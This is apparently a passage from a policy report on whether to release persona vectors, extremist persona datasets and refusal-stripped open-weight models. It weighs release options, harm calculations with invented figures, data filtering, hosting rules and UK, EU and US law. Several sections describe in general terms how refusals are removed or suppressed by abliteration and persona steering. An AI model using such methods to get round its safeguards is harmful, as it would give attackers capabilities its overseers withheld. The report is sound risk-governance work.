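| Private report before publication | Someone can change the system for all its users | A vector that disables refusals in an unreleased model |
| Review before the work | The harmful material does not exist yet and the reviewer can alter the plan | A proposed dataset for a named violent movement |
| Withholding the method | The method is new, hard to find and enough to cause harm | A technique that makes difficult personas easy to extract |
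| Staged release | Each stage can produce evidence that would stop the next | Test results first, then code |
| Restricted access | The restriction starts before the first public copy | An exact vector that other teams need for replication |
| Open publication | Attackers could easily get the same thing and defenders learn from it | A monitoring method tested on a generic trait |

The hardest case is a working vector for a named violent movement in a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Nobody can repair those copies, and the general method is public, so reporting the problem privately or withholding the method offers little protection. The researcher controls the vector and the persona dataset only until the first upload, so any review has to happen before the code or an early version of the paper goes online.

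## Choosing what to publish and who may have it

A team that has found a persona vector can usually publish several things, from the finding itself to a ready-to-run model, and it can decide on each one separately. But publishing one can defeat the purpose of withholding another. If the team keeps the vector private but posts the code and prompts used to produce it, others could recreate it in about an afternoon.

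### Six ways to release

The six main options differ in whom they stop and in what they cost other researchers.

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | No misuse, though other teams can catch errors | All later control | Harm appears after people have made copies |
| Finding without code | Misuse by people who cannot rebuild the experiment | Weeks of work for every team that wants to check it | A skilled reader rebuilds it and posts the result |
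| Code without vectors | Misuse by people who can load a file but cannot run research code | An exact check of the published scores | One person runs the code and shares the vector |
| Gated access | Casual and anonymous downloads | Staff time for years, and access for researchers without an institution | An approved user leaks a copy, or nobody checks applicants properly |
| Delayed release | Misuse during the delay | Time for defenders as well | Nobody uses the delay to prepare, or another team publishes first |
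| No release | Misuse of this team's copy | All outside checking and reuse | Someone else finds the same thing, or steals the files |

A team can combine these options, for example by publishing the finding now, putting the dataset behind a gate and never releasing the vector. A gate has to be in place before the first copy becomes public, and GPT-4chan's was not. A delay helps only if people use the time, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

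### What steering researchers hold back

Moskvoretskii and colleagues state that their materials contain only descriptions of the method and no harmful vectors, but they also published the code and prompts used to make the vectors. Someone could rebuild the "evil" vector by having the model write 100 short passages in the evil character and a matching set in the harmless one. The model could generate these passages, about 10,000 words in total, in minutes on the single graphics processor used in the study.

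When the code is published, withholding the vector stops only people who could load a file of numbers but could not run the code. Any programmer who could build a public vector into an application for others could also compute the vector, so withholding it works only if none of them chooses to do so.

The paper's impact statement is mostly about a different danger, in which someone inside a company secretly steers a public chatbot and harms its users. It includes the reasonable argument that such an attacker needs expertise and access to the model's activations, and that large providers would probably notice the steering during testing. But an extremist who runs an open-weight model at home already has that access, and nobody tests that person's copy.

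The statement also cites the study's focus on base models, which the public seldom uses, as a safeguard, but the study's results weaken it. A vector from the finished base model raised the chat version's evil score by 11.3 points, more than half of the 19.4-point increase from a vector taken from the chat version.

Zeng and colleagues held back more, including their prompts for getting round refusals, so a reader cannot get their "evil" vector just by running the released code. The remaining obstacle is writing and testing new prompts, since the computing takes little time. Zeng and colleagues estimate that even an exhaustive search for the best way to steer one trait takes about 10 hours on a graphics processor.

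*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) promises to release all the code needed to replicate its results, but not the specific settings that could weaken the safeguards of models in use. It also reports safety scores only as totals and prints none of the harmful replies.

Wicaksana and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice. They published their prompts, vectors and code, even though "evil" was one of their seven traits, but withheld the text that the steered models wrote. Withholding the text spares readers some unpleasant material, but anyone with the vectors can generate more. The choice is still defensible, because the data for the "evil" trait came from Anthropic's earlier study and the vector added little to what people could already get.

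Their steering method may deserve more scrutiny from reviewers than their vectors, because it reduces one obstacle to building a detailed extremist persona, the difficulty of combining traits. The method keeps changing where it applies each trait as the model writes, so that the traits interfere less with one another. In one test, it made a model respond about a third more strongly to the "evil" vector than the best earlier method did, though the response to the sycophancy vector fell by about a third.

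In 2025, another team trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many thousands of separate directions, for two popular open-weight models. Some directions corresponded to villains, psychological manipulation and discriminatory remarks. The team put the autoencoders and its code online, and a public website later added an interface that let visitors steer the models without writing code.

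The release also helped defenders. The team had made the models misbehave by training them on bad medical advice, and removing ten of the directions made them misbehave much less often. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used public autoencoders for the same two models to study how models represent moral concepts such as care and loyalty. A website's operator can also record use, limit the strength of the steering or remove a direction, which isn't possible with files that people have downloaded.

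### Reversible directions and cautious defaults

A team that publishes a direction for making models safer also has to consider that someone could reverse it. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) used such directions to make two models' text less toxic, and they acknowledge that steering in the opposite direction could make it more toxic. They found that steering only some of the words kept most of the effect and did less damage to the text. That improvement would probably also help someone who wanted toxic text.

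Eshraghi and colleagues argue that the risk is limited because the user needs access to the model's activations and a trained sparse autoencoder. This is a good argument for commercial chatbots but a weak one for open-weight models, since anyone can access their activations and public autoencoders exist for several popular ones. The paper prints some toxic replies with warnings but omits those with slurs against particular groups because they would add little scientific value.

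*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* advises developers to add safeguards that process the model's output. Yu and colleagues advise anyone who releases steering code to document it, choose conservative default settings and test for side effects on bias, toxicity and refusal. A conservative default might, for example, steer only weakly until the user changes the setting.

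Output checks and cautious defaults mainly prevent accidents, such as a student unknowingly running a chatbot with weakened refusals. Someone who wants harmful text can switch off the checks and change the defaults. Tests for side effects are more useful to a reviewer because they produce evidence before release. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering vectors change how often attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeed, and that the effect grows with model size.

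The tests should cover both signs of a direction. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which calls steering "inherently dual use", evaluates each behaviour in both directions. It also found that a setting could pass the ability tests chosen to protect the model and still damage abilities they did not cover. Passing a team's own tests is therefore only partly reassuring.

Publication checklists may not prompt researchers to think about any of this. One common question is what safeguards a paper describes for data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. *Angular Steering* (2025), which presents a method for controlling a model's behaviour by rotating its activations, answers that the question does not apply because the paper releases no data or models. That is a fair reading, but it means that a steering method, and arguably a vector,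 can fall outside the question.

*Memory Inception* (2026), another steering paper, releases code, evaluation scripts and test materials, but no ready-to-use service for hidden steering. For sensitive steering files, it recommends disclosure, access control, usage logs and human review.

### Agreements and passwords

Research on extremist language provides an existing example of restricted access. For *IYKYK*, researchers collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront and an incel forum and trained models on them. They share the posts and models only with verified researchers who request them and accept a memorandum of understanding requiring responsible use.

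The posts were already public, so the gate cannot keep the text from anyone willing to collect it, but it does prevent people from anonymously downloading the whole collection at once. The researchers worry about toxic text, unjust profiling and authorities prosecuting people pre-emptively. An agreement can address those risks by setting terms for how an institution uses the data.

The posts are valuable to approved researchers. In the best case, further training on posts from the incel forum raised a model's score from 56.9 to 62.1 out of 100 on judging how radical a text was. The texts in that test were mostly jihadist or alt-right, so material from one movement can evidently help a detector recognise others.

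Researchers can usually keep a dataset out of future models' training data by publishing it as an encrypted archive with the password printed beside the download link. Anyone who reads the page can still open the archive, but the automated programs that collect web pages for training normally cannot. This is useful for persona datasets, because a model trained on one may learn the persona, and for test questions, because a model that has already seen them gets misleadingly good scores.

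A single dataset of 50,000 recruitment dialogues, stored as separate documents, would increase the number of extremist documents in a billion-document collection by about a tenth. Protecting the archive with a password takes almost no effort, but it does not hinder a person with bad intentions, and it stops working once somebody posts an unpacked copy.

### How the worked decisions compare harm with a ceiling

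The next three cases and all their numbers are invented. In each, the reviewer has already decided that one release may add at most 0.01 serious assaults a year, or one a century. The reviewer uses the formula for added harm to find which options stay within this limit, then chooses the one most useful to research.

The ceiling is a value judgement, and a team that plans many releases should divide it among them. In each case, the most important question is how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the decision.

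### A hostile-persona vector for a small older model

A team has a vector that makes a small open-weight model from several years ago insult everyone, including its users. The team wants to publish the vector, the code and its test results so that others can check a monitoring method.

About 200 people a year would try to get such a character out of this model. Existing means work for 90% of them, and the vector would work for 93%. People who have the character commit a serious assault with a yearly probability of 2 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the rest. Full release therefore adds

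200 × 0.03 × 0.0001 = 0.0006 assaults a year,

or about one every 1,700 years. If the team published the code without the vector, success might still rise to 92%. Keeping the vector back would then prevent one assault every 5,000 years, and other teams would lose the exact check. On these numbers, full release is the better choice.

The table shows how far each assumption would have to move, with the others unchanged, for full release to reach the ceiling.

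| Assumption | Value used | Value at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try each year | 200 | About 3,300 |
| Success with existing means | 90% | 43% |
| Yearly chance of assault with the character, however people got it | 2 in 10,000 | About 18 in 10,000 |
| Yearly chance of assault with the steered character only | 2 in 10,000 | 2.5 in 10,000 |

The decision is most sensitive to the chance that someone using the steered character commits an assault. That chance could rise if a steered character lasts longer than a prompted one and so has more influence. The calculation assumes that everyone who can use the vector switches to it, so a small change in that chance applies to 186 people, not just the six who gain access.

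Nobody could measure such a small change in behaviour, but the team can run long conversations with the steered character and the prompted one to see whether the steered one lasts longer. If it does not, the argument for full release still holds.

If the steered character clearly lasts longer, the team should publish the code without the vector. Suppose the steered character raised the yearly chance of assault to 3 in 10,000. Full release would then add about 0.019 assaults a year, nearly twice the ceiling. Publishing only the code would give the steered character to perhaps 20 people who could run it, and would add about 0.002 assaults a year.

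The team should also try the vector on newer models from the same developer. If it worked on a popular current model, the number of people who would try could easily exceed 3,300.

### A large dataset of synthetic recruitment dialogues

Another team has used a stripped model to write 50,000 dialogues in which a recruiter for a violent movement wins over a hesitant newcomer. The team wants other researchers to train detectors on them. Since the dialogues are plain text, people could also use them to train almost any open-weight model, including future ones.

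Each year 1,000 people want a chatbot that recruits convincingly over a long conversation, and existing means work for 60% of them. If the dataset were public, that share would rise to 80%, mostly because somebody would train a model on it and share the model. Having such a chatbot raises a person's yearly chance of committing a serious assault by 2 in 10,000. Full release adds

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.0002 = 0.04 assaults a year,

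which is four times the ceiling.

Restricting access to approved teams reduces the harm, but a leak would be permanent. Suppose each approved team has a 0.1% chance of leaking the dataset in any year, and that a leak has the same effect as a full release.

| | 10 approved teams | 50 approved teams |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak within 1 year | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Chance of a leak within 10 years | 9.5% | 39.4% |
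| Expected assaults in year 10 | 0.004 | 0.016 |

The expected harm stays below the ceiling for the whole decade with ten teams, but passes it during the sixth year with fifty. The researchers should therefore approve about ten teams at a time, provided that the law lets those teams hold the dialogues, and require each team to delete its copy when its project ends. They should restrict access to the prompts in the same way, because anyone with the prompts could generate the dialogues again. They can publish the finding and the detectors' scores.

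This decision depends most on how well existing means work. If they already worked for 75% of people, full release would add 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.01 assaults a year, exactly at the ceiling, and a gate would be hard to justify. To test this before release, the researchers can train a small model on the dialogues, compare it in long conversations with a stripped model that has only a role-play prompt, and then delete the trained model.

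The team should also test whether the synthetic dialogues improve a detector more than real posts do. In *IYKYK*, posts from one movement improved the detection of others, so real posts that researchers can already get under an agreement might train a detector equally well. If the dialogues add no further improvement, even a gated release has little justification, and the team should not share the dataset.

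### A refusal-removal method for much larger models

A third hypothetical team can remove refusals from open-weight models several times larger than any that earlier methods could handle. A real team would have to show that earlier methods do fail on models this large, since Young found that safeguards are not consistently harder to remove from newer models. The larger models are also more capable, so the main danger in this case is practical help with attacks.

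Suppose that 2,000 people a year would misuse such a model, and that 10% of them can already get one without refusals. If the team published its code, enthusiasts would put stripped versions online and the share would rise to 60%. Access raises each person's yearly chance of carrying out an attack by 5 in 10,000, and an average attack does ten times as much harm as a serious assault. Publishing the code adds

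2,000 × 0.50 × 0.0005 × 10 = 5,

or the equivalent of five assaults a year. That is 500 times the ceiling.

Other researchers may find the method on their own. Suppose this would take them two years if the team published nothing, but one year if the team announced that the removal was possible.

| What the team publishes now | When the method becomes public | Added harm over two years, in assaults |
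|---|---|---|
| Finding and code | At once | 10 |
| Finding without code | After 12 months | 5 |
| Nothing | After 24 months | 0 |

Here, publishing even the bare finding does far more harm than the ceiling on harm allows. Publishing the equivalent finding for a generic persona vector would do almost no harm, because everyone in the field already knows that such vectors exist.

The team should publish nothing for now, but it can report the method privately to developers, who can test models they have not yet released. It can also let approved evaluators send questions to a stripped model on a server the team controls, with the access control, logs and human review that *Memory Inception* recommends. The team should set a date, perhaps six months ahead, to reconsider, because models and existing means will have changed by then.

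This decision would be the same if the numbers were moderately wrong or if someone else were going to publish soon. If another team were only a month from publishing, waiting would still prevent harm equivalent to about 0.4 assaults (5 ÷ 12).

The decision would change if one of the factors were close to zero. This could happen if equally capable versions of the same models with refusals removed are already online, or if removing the refusals damages the models so badly that their help is useless. The team can probably check both within days. A large enough benefit could also justify publication, but it would have to prevent more harm each year than five assaults cause.

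### Questions for the researchers

A reviewer can put these questions to a team before it uploads anything:

1. What exactly will go online, and could a reader use it to rebuild anything you are holding back?
2. Is any of it online already, for instance in a code repository or an early version of the paper?
3. Who might misuse it, and how often would they succeed today with a prompt, a stripped model or a vector they computed themselves?
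4. How often does the model refuse harmful requests without steering, and when you steer it in each direction?
5. Does the character last longer in a long conversation than a prompted one?
6. Does the vector, dataset or method also work on newer or larger models?
7. What could other researchers do with the most harmful item that they could not do with the finding and the code?
8. Who will handle requests for access in five years' time?
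9. Which test result would have persuaded you not to publish?

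## What developers, hosting sites and the law can do

Once a persona vector, a persona dataset or a stripped model is public, the researchers who released it can delete the original file but not the copies. Developers can still change what their next models learn, and hosting sites can make a file harder to find and run. Courts can punish people for some kinds of possession and distribution, but none of these measures changes a model already on someone's private computer.

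### Filtering the training data

A model that refuses a request may still know the answer, and people can get at it by removing the refusal. If developers take dangerous material out of the training data, the model learns less of it, and removing refusals cannot recover what the model never learned.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters that it announced in October 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws late in training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage that rewards a model for solving problems. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

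Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the removal, giving each three attempts to produce a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in widely used software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the company's figures for its previous model and a rival one.

| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
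| Kimi K3.1 Pro without filtering (not released) | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |

Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's 57.2-point gain over Kimi K3. The filtered model still succeeded about four times out of five, which makes it a powerful hacking tool.

The result looks better when judged by marginal risk. The unfiltered version would have scored 4.8 points above DeepSeek's model, but the released version scores 4.7 points below it, so on this test Moonshot gave attackers little that they lacked. The company set itself a similar standard. According to Maier, it did not want open weights to extend what any model can do in this field, and it says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. As with any comparison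 with the latest models, total risk can still grow under this standard as the leading models improve.

### Whether filtering could remove an extremist persona

According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering affected only later stages of training. That would be too late to prevent an extremist persona, because the "evil" direction forms near the start of pretraining. A developer would have to filter from the beginning.

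The filter would also make mistakes. The AI models in the Dolma study flagged about one document in 1,000. At that rate, a developer who deleted every flagged document from a collection of 5 billion would lose about 5 million, half of them wrongly. Losing 0.1% of the data would hardly affect the model's general ability. But the wrongly flagged documents in the study included news reports and heated political argument, which probably help a model learn to distinguish extremism from reporting or ordinary anger.

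Nobody appears to have trained a model without extremist text and then measured how well it recognises extremism. The closest evidence comes from *IYKYK*, which found that a model became better at judging how radical other texts were after further training on posts from an incel forum. Removing extremist text from training would therefore probably make a model worse at recognising extremism, though the loss could be larger or smaller than that gain.

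A developer could delete manifestos and recruitment posts from the training data but keep court judgments, journalism and scholarship about extremists. The model would still learn whom a movement hates and how it recruits, but from text that contains few examples of how its members write. This would probably weaken an extremist persona's jargon and doctrine more than its hostility, which models also learn from fiction and ordinary quarrels. The model would also be worse at recognizing coded slang, unless the scholarship explained it.

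Users could restore some of the material that filtering removes from a model's training data. A few examples in the prompt made GPT-3 answer like a QAnon believer, and further training can supply much more text. Filtering would therefore make a vector on its own less useful to an extremist but a persona dataset more useful, which is a reason to restrict access to these datasets even if filtering works.

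The most practical compromise is to train two systems, a public model that never sees first-person extremist text and a separate classifier that does, but can only score posts, not write them. A research group could test this by applying Moonshot's comparison to a character instead of a skill. It would train two small language models on the same data, except that only one would get the extremist documents, then measure how strongly a persona vector steers each model and how well each recognises extremist posts.

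### Making refusals harder to remove

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism describes current safeguards as a thin layer over a capable model. He wants developers to build refusal in so deeply that removing it would also destroy the abilities that make the model worth taking, but says no developer has convincingly shown in public how to do this. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by NPR, finds flaws and trade-offs both in attempts to make safeguards resist tampering and in restrictions on access.

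A model that still refuses after abliteration might comply when steered, since Zhong and Li suppressed nearly all of one model's refusals with a persona direction alone. Developers who test only abliteration could miss this, so they should also test persona vectors. They should compute new vectors on the hardened model, because its training may have taught it to resist only the known ones.

### What hosting sites forbid

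As written, Hugging Face's rules cover all the materials in question. Uploaders must reduce risk before posting anything that could generate pro-terror material, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Hugging Face can remove files and close accounts, and users can contest its decisions. Clear violations are "subject to immediate action", according to the policy text ConductAtlas quotes.

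A vector for a violent persona could be used to generate such material, so its uploader would have to take precautions. Models with their refusals removed could generate it too, yet thousands of them remain on Hugging Face, openly labeled as such. The site apparently does not treat removing refusals as a violation in itself.

Hugging Face has explained its rules largely in terms of consent. *Announcing our new Community Policy* mentions consent to what users see and to how the site represents people's identities. Consent works well as a test for fake sexual images of a real person, who has either agreed to them or not, but it is a poor guide to a persona that recruits for an extremist cause. The user may consent enthusiastically, and the eventual victim has no part in the conversation.

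GitHub has a more specific rule against projects that are designed for, or encourage, using language models to create violent extremist propaganda. It judges each project in context, including how its makers configured and marketed it. General steering code should be allowed, but a repository that packages the same code with prompts for one violent movement might not be, unless its research purpose is obvious. GitHub separately bans sharing manifestos and other media intended to praise or spread violent extremist ideology, so researchers who put source texts in a public repository should expect questions about them.

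An uploader who puts a file behind Hugging Face's access gate can approve each request individually or let the site approve everyone automatically. Automatic approval gives the uploader a record of who has a copy, based on the identities people claim, but it doesn't keep anyone out. A researcher who promises a gated release should say which kind of approval it will use.

### How well the rules work in practice

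Enforcement is hard partly because there are so many models. Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million by July 2026, over 200,000 more than at the end of February. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* adds that models are difficult to moderate because they change quickly and can produce ever more varied content. Moderators also have to run a model to find out how it behaves, whereas they can see what is wrong with a picture by looking at it.

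Hugging Face says it removes models that break its rules, but there have been reports of uploads that can produce non-consensual sexual images and other harmful material, according to a guide from Australia's online safety regulator (eSafety Commissioner, *Hugging Face*). A partner company scans models for malicious code. The scan protects people who download files, but it would not detect a persona vector, which contains only numbers.

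The best evidence on enforcement concerns images. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms, audited the applications that people can run in a browser on Hugging Face's own servers. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, report three tests:

- They collected up to 100 of the most popular applications for each of 14 tasks and had an AI model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output, and none checked the user's request or picture.
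- They asked nine leading image-editing models to undress a person in an AI-generated picture, using one plain sentence. Seven did so.
- They put up image-editing applications of their own, which returned only an error message, and recorded what people asked for. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture and 6.7% involved a minor.

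About six in ten of all requests were to undress or sexualise someone, although the applications were not advertised for this and Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content without explicit consent. The audit may have missed safeguards outside the applications' own code, and Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people.

The figures on demand probably do not apply to extremist personas, which far fewer people seem to want. The figures on safeguards are more relevant, because they suggest that application developers rarely add checks voluntarily. Hugging Face could add some itself, since these applications run on its servers.

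### Copying after a removal

The sooner a site removes a file, the less likely it is that someone has already posted a copy elsewhere. Suppose each person who downloads the file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. After n downloads, the chance of at least one copy is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% after 100 downloads and about 75% after 1,400, roughly the number GPT-4chan had reached when Hugging Face disabled it.

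Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals from models, told NPR that he is working to keep the tool available in case sites such as Hugging Face take down models altered this way. Removing a model can still deter people who would have tried it only because it was easy to download. In the formula for added harm, removal lowers N, the number of people who try, more than it lowers the success rate of those who persist.

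To stop people from uploading the same vector again, a site can measure the angle between each new upload and the original. It should not rely only on finding identical files, because rounding the numbers changes the file but hardly changes the direction. The invented cruelty vector (0.6, 0.8) and a slightly altered copy (0.61, 0.79) have a cosine of 0.9999, so a program would easily match them. The site should also look for cosines near −1, since a reversed copy works equally well when applied with the opposite sign. This check would not catch a vector that had already been built into a model's weights or one computed afresh from different prompts.

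### UK law on terrorist material

Jonathan Hall, the United Kingdom's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation until November 2026, analysed how the law applies to each stage of making and using an AI system. Hall (2025) explains in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* that a person who publishes propaganda written by AI commits the same offences as someone who writes it by hand. The people who made or supplied the model are much harder to prosecute.

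A persona vector falls largely outside these offences. It is a crime to distribute a terrorist publication, one that encourages acts of terrorism or is useful for them, but Hall thinks the offence covers existing publications, not tools that generate new ones. The Serious Crime Act 2007 punishes some people who help others commit crimes. In principle, it could apply to someone who supplies an AI tool believing the recipient will use it to invite support for a banned organisation. Hall expects such cases to be rare, since a supplier seldom knows what a chatbot will write, and the Act has a defence for people who acted reasonably.

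Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it an offence to possess information of practical use to terrorists. Hall thinks this could apply to a whole model if somebody had specially adapted it to help plan attacks. A model trained further on attack manuals would probably meet that description, but one stripped only of its refusals probably would not, because removing refusals makes a model more likely to answer questions on any subject, including terrorism.

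A dataset carries the greatest legal risk of the three because people can read its text. The 50,000 invented recruitment dialogues could include terrorist publications, and any practical instructions in them could fall under section 58. A gate also helps legally, because the publication offence takes account of who is likely to receive the material and in what circumstances, and a few approved laboratories are a very different audience from the public.

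Section 58 allows a defence of reasonable excuse that expressly includes academic research, but the offence of distributing a terrorist publication has no such exemption. That offence requires intent or recklessness, and a person who did not intend to encourage terrorism has a defence if it was clear that the material did not express their views or have their endorsement. A prominent statement of purpose in the dataset's files therefore helps more than a general mention of ethics in the paper.

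Hall concludes that a person commits no terrorism offence by talking alone with a radicalising chatbot, unless the conversation produces practical instructions or amounts to preparing an attack. This is because nobody has published anything to another person, and inciting a chatbot is not a crime.

### Hall's proposed offence

Hall considered a new offence of making or supplying an AI tool for terrorist propaganda, modelled on the law against hacking tools. The offence would apply however far the maker was from the eventual user. But a broad version could cover a satirist experimenting with a chatbot, or the developer of a general model who knows that a few of its millions of users will misuse it. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that somebody had designed a tool for the narrow kinds of statement that terrorism law forbids. He therefore prefers an offence covering programs specifically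 designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality.

Hall's suggested offence might not cover vectors, because it refers to a computer program and a vector is only data. The law on hacking tools covers both. The offence would also need an exception based on purpose, because a vector for a neo-Nazi persona could be specifically designed to produce hateful text that researchers use to train a detector.

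Hall wrote in July 2025 that he knew of no chatbots designed for terrorist radicalisation and saw little evidence that new laws were needed to deal with an existing problem. The early-stage Nazi model that Sarah Womer discovered in 2026 slightly weakens that position. In December 2025 the Home Secretary agreed to consider his recommendation within wider plans for AI legislation (Mahmood, 2025, *Response to the 2023 annual report*). Rupert Jones succeeded Hall in November 2026, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer’s website*.

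Parliament has so far created an offence of this kind only for tools that generate images of child sexual abuse, as the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Round 2* (2026) pointed out while the bill was before Parliament. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply such a tool, though the official text still marks the section, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, as not yet in force. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to hold these tools for testing, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. An earlier press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, gives AI developers and child protection charities as examples of possible testers.

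If Parliament copied this arrangement for extremist tools, a university team might need a minister's permission to keep the vector it was studying. That would be a heavy burden for a small group, but researchers would no longer have to judge for themselves who may hold the material.

The government is expected to use its new powers to extend the Online Safety Act's coverage of AI chatbots, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*. Duties on companies that offer chatbots would do little about models that people run on their own computers.

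### European and American law

The EU AI Act of 2024 mainly regulates companies that provide AI. It excuses developers of free, open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless a model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Developers of those models, open or not, must test them with simulated attacks and reduce the risks they find. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only after using about a third of the computing power the original needed. Removing refusals or computing a vector takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, though a researcher who releases one for any purpose may lose the exemption.

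A separate EU regulation requires hosting services to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. It exempts material published for research or education. Its definition of such content fits a dataset of recruitment dialogues much better than a file of numbers.

The EU has gone further on sexual images. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on "nudifier" systems, to apply from 2 December if the Council of the EU also adopted it. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban covers systems designed to make such images and systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. A similar requirement for safeguards against terrorist propaganda would affect every stripped model, whatever its maker intended.

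American law protects far more speech. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish a person for advocating violence only if the speech is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A published dataset of extremist dialogues would rarely meet that test. The main exceptions are teaching someone to make explosives for a violent crime and working with a designated foreign terrorist organisation, which can count as material support even if the help consists of words.

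The First Amendment more clearly protects a paper explaining a method than the vectors or weights released with it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court might rule differently on vectors and weights, which are numbers that people can't read the way they read code. Hugging Face and GitHub may remove whatever they like, because the First Amendment restrains governments and not private companies.

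The table gives the likely position for a researcher who has no terrorist purpose and no link with a banned group.

| | UK terrorism law | EU AI Act | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector | Probably no offence | Probably no duties for its maker | Probably lawful, but less settled than for text |
| Persona dataset | Risky if it encourages terrorism or gives instructions | Not a model, though the rules on terrorist content may apply | Protected in most cases |
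| Stripped model | Probably no offence unless adapted for planning attacks | Probably no duties for the person who stripped it | Probably lawful, but less settled than for text |

### Removal tests and concentrated power

The law seldom reaches the people who make these files, so Hadley wants to place duties on developers, hosting sites and inference providers (companies that run models for paying customers). Before publishing weights, a developer would try to remove the model's refusals and report the result. Hadley, whose organisation built the benchmark on terrorist requests, knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. If the removal succeeded and the model was highly capable, it might be right to control the release or not release the model at all. Inference providers would have to check customers who run models whose refusals have been removed on a large scale.

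Weidmann told NPR that AI is a tool for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and that criminals will use it as they use other tools. He sees a danger in letting a few companies, a "very small set of entities," decide what is acceptable. He fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

Like Weidmann, Hadley values open models, both for their privacy and for the independence they give to countries and organisations that could never build their own. He wants better engineering rather than fewer releases. The two men disagree about what should happen when a model fails a test. Hadley thinks people can probably remove the safeguards of every open-weight model, so almost all would fail, and the decision would depend on how capable a model must be to count as too dangerous. Weidmann's objection is serious here, because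 whoever sets that threshold decides which models the public may run.

This argument is less convincing against the other proposals. Publishing a test result takes nothing away from anyone, as long as the developer reports only whether removal worked, not how. Checks by inference providers would leave people free to run models on their own machines, but customers would lose some of the privacy that leads many of them to choose open models.

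Applied to persona vectors, Weidmann's argument supports publishing methods and general steering tools, which let people study and change models without a company's permission. A finished vector for one violent movement adds little to that freedom. But somebody has to decide which movements count as violent, and governments have abused that power. Hall mentions that Turkey treated people as members of a banned terrorist organisation because they had used a particular messaging app.

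A removal test would be fairer if it measured what a model can do without its refusals, as well as whether they can be removed. The tester could compare the stripped model with models that are already public, as Moonshot compared its filtered model with DeepSeek's. Developers could then release a model that added nothing dangerous, even if anyone could remove its refusals within an hour, and they would have a reason to filter their training data. An outside group should run the test, because a developer that wants to publish has little incentive to try hard to break its own safeguards.
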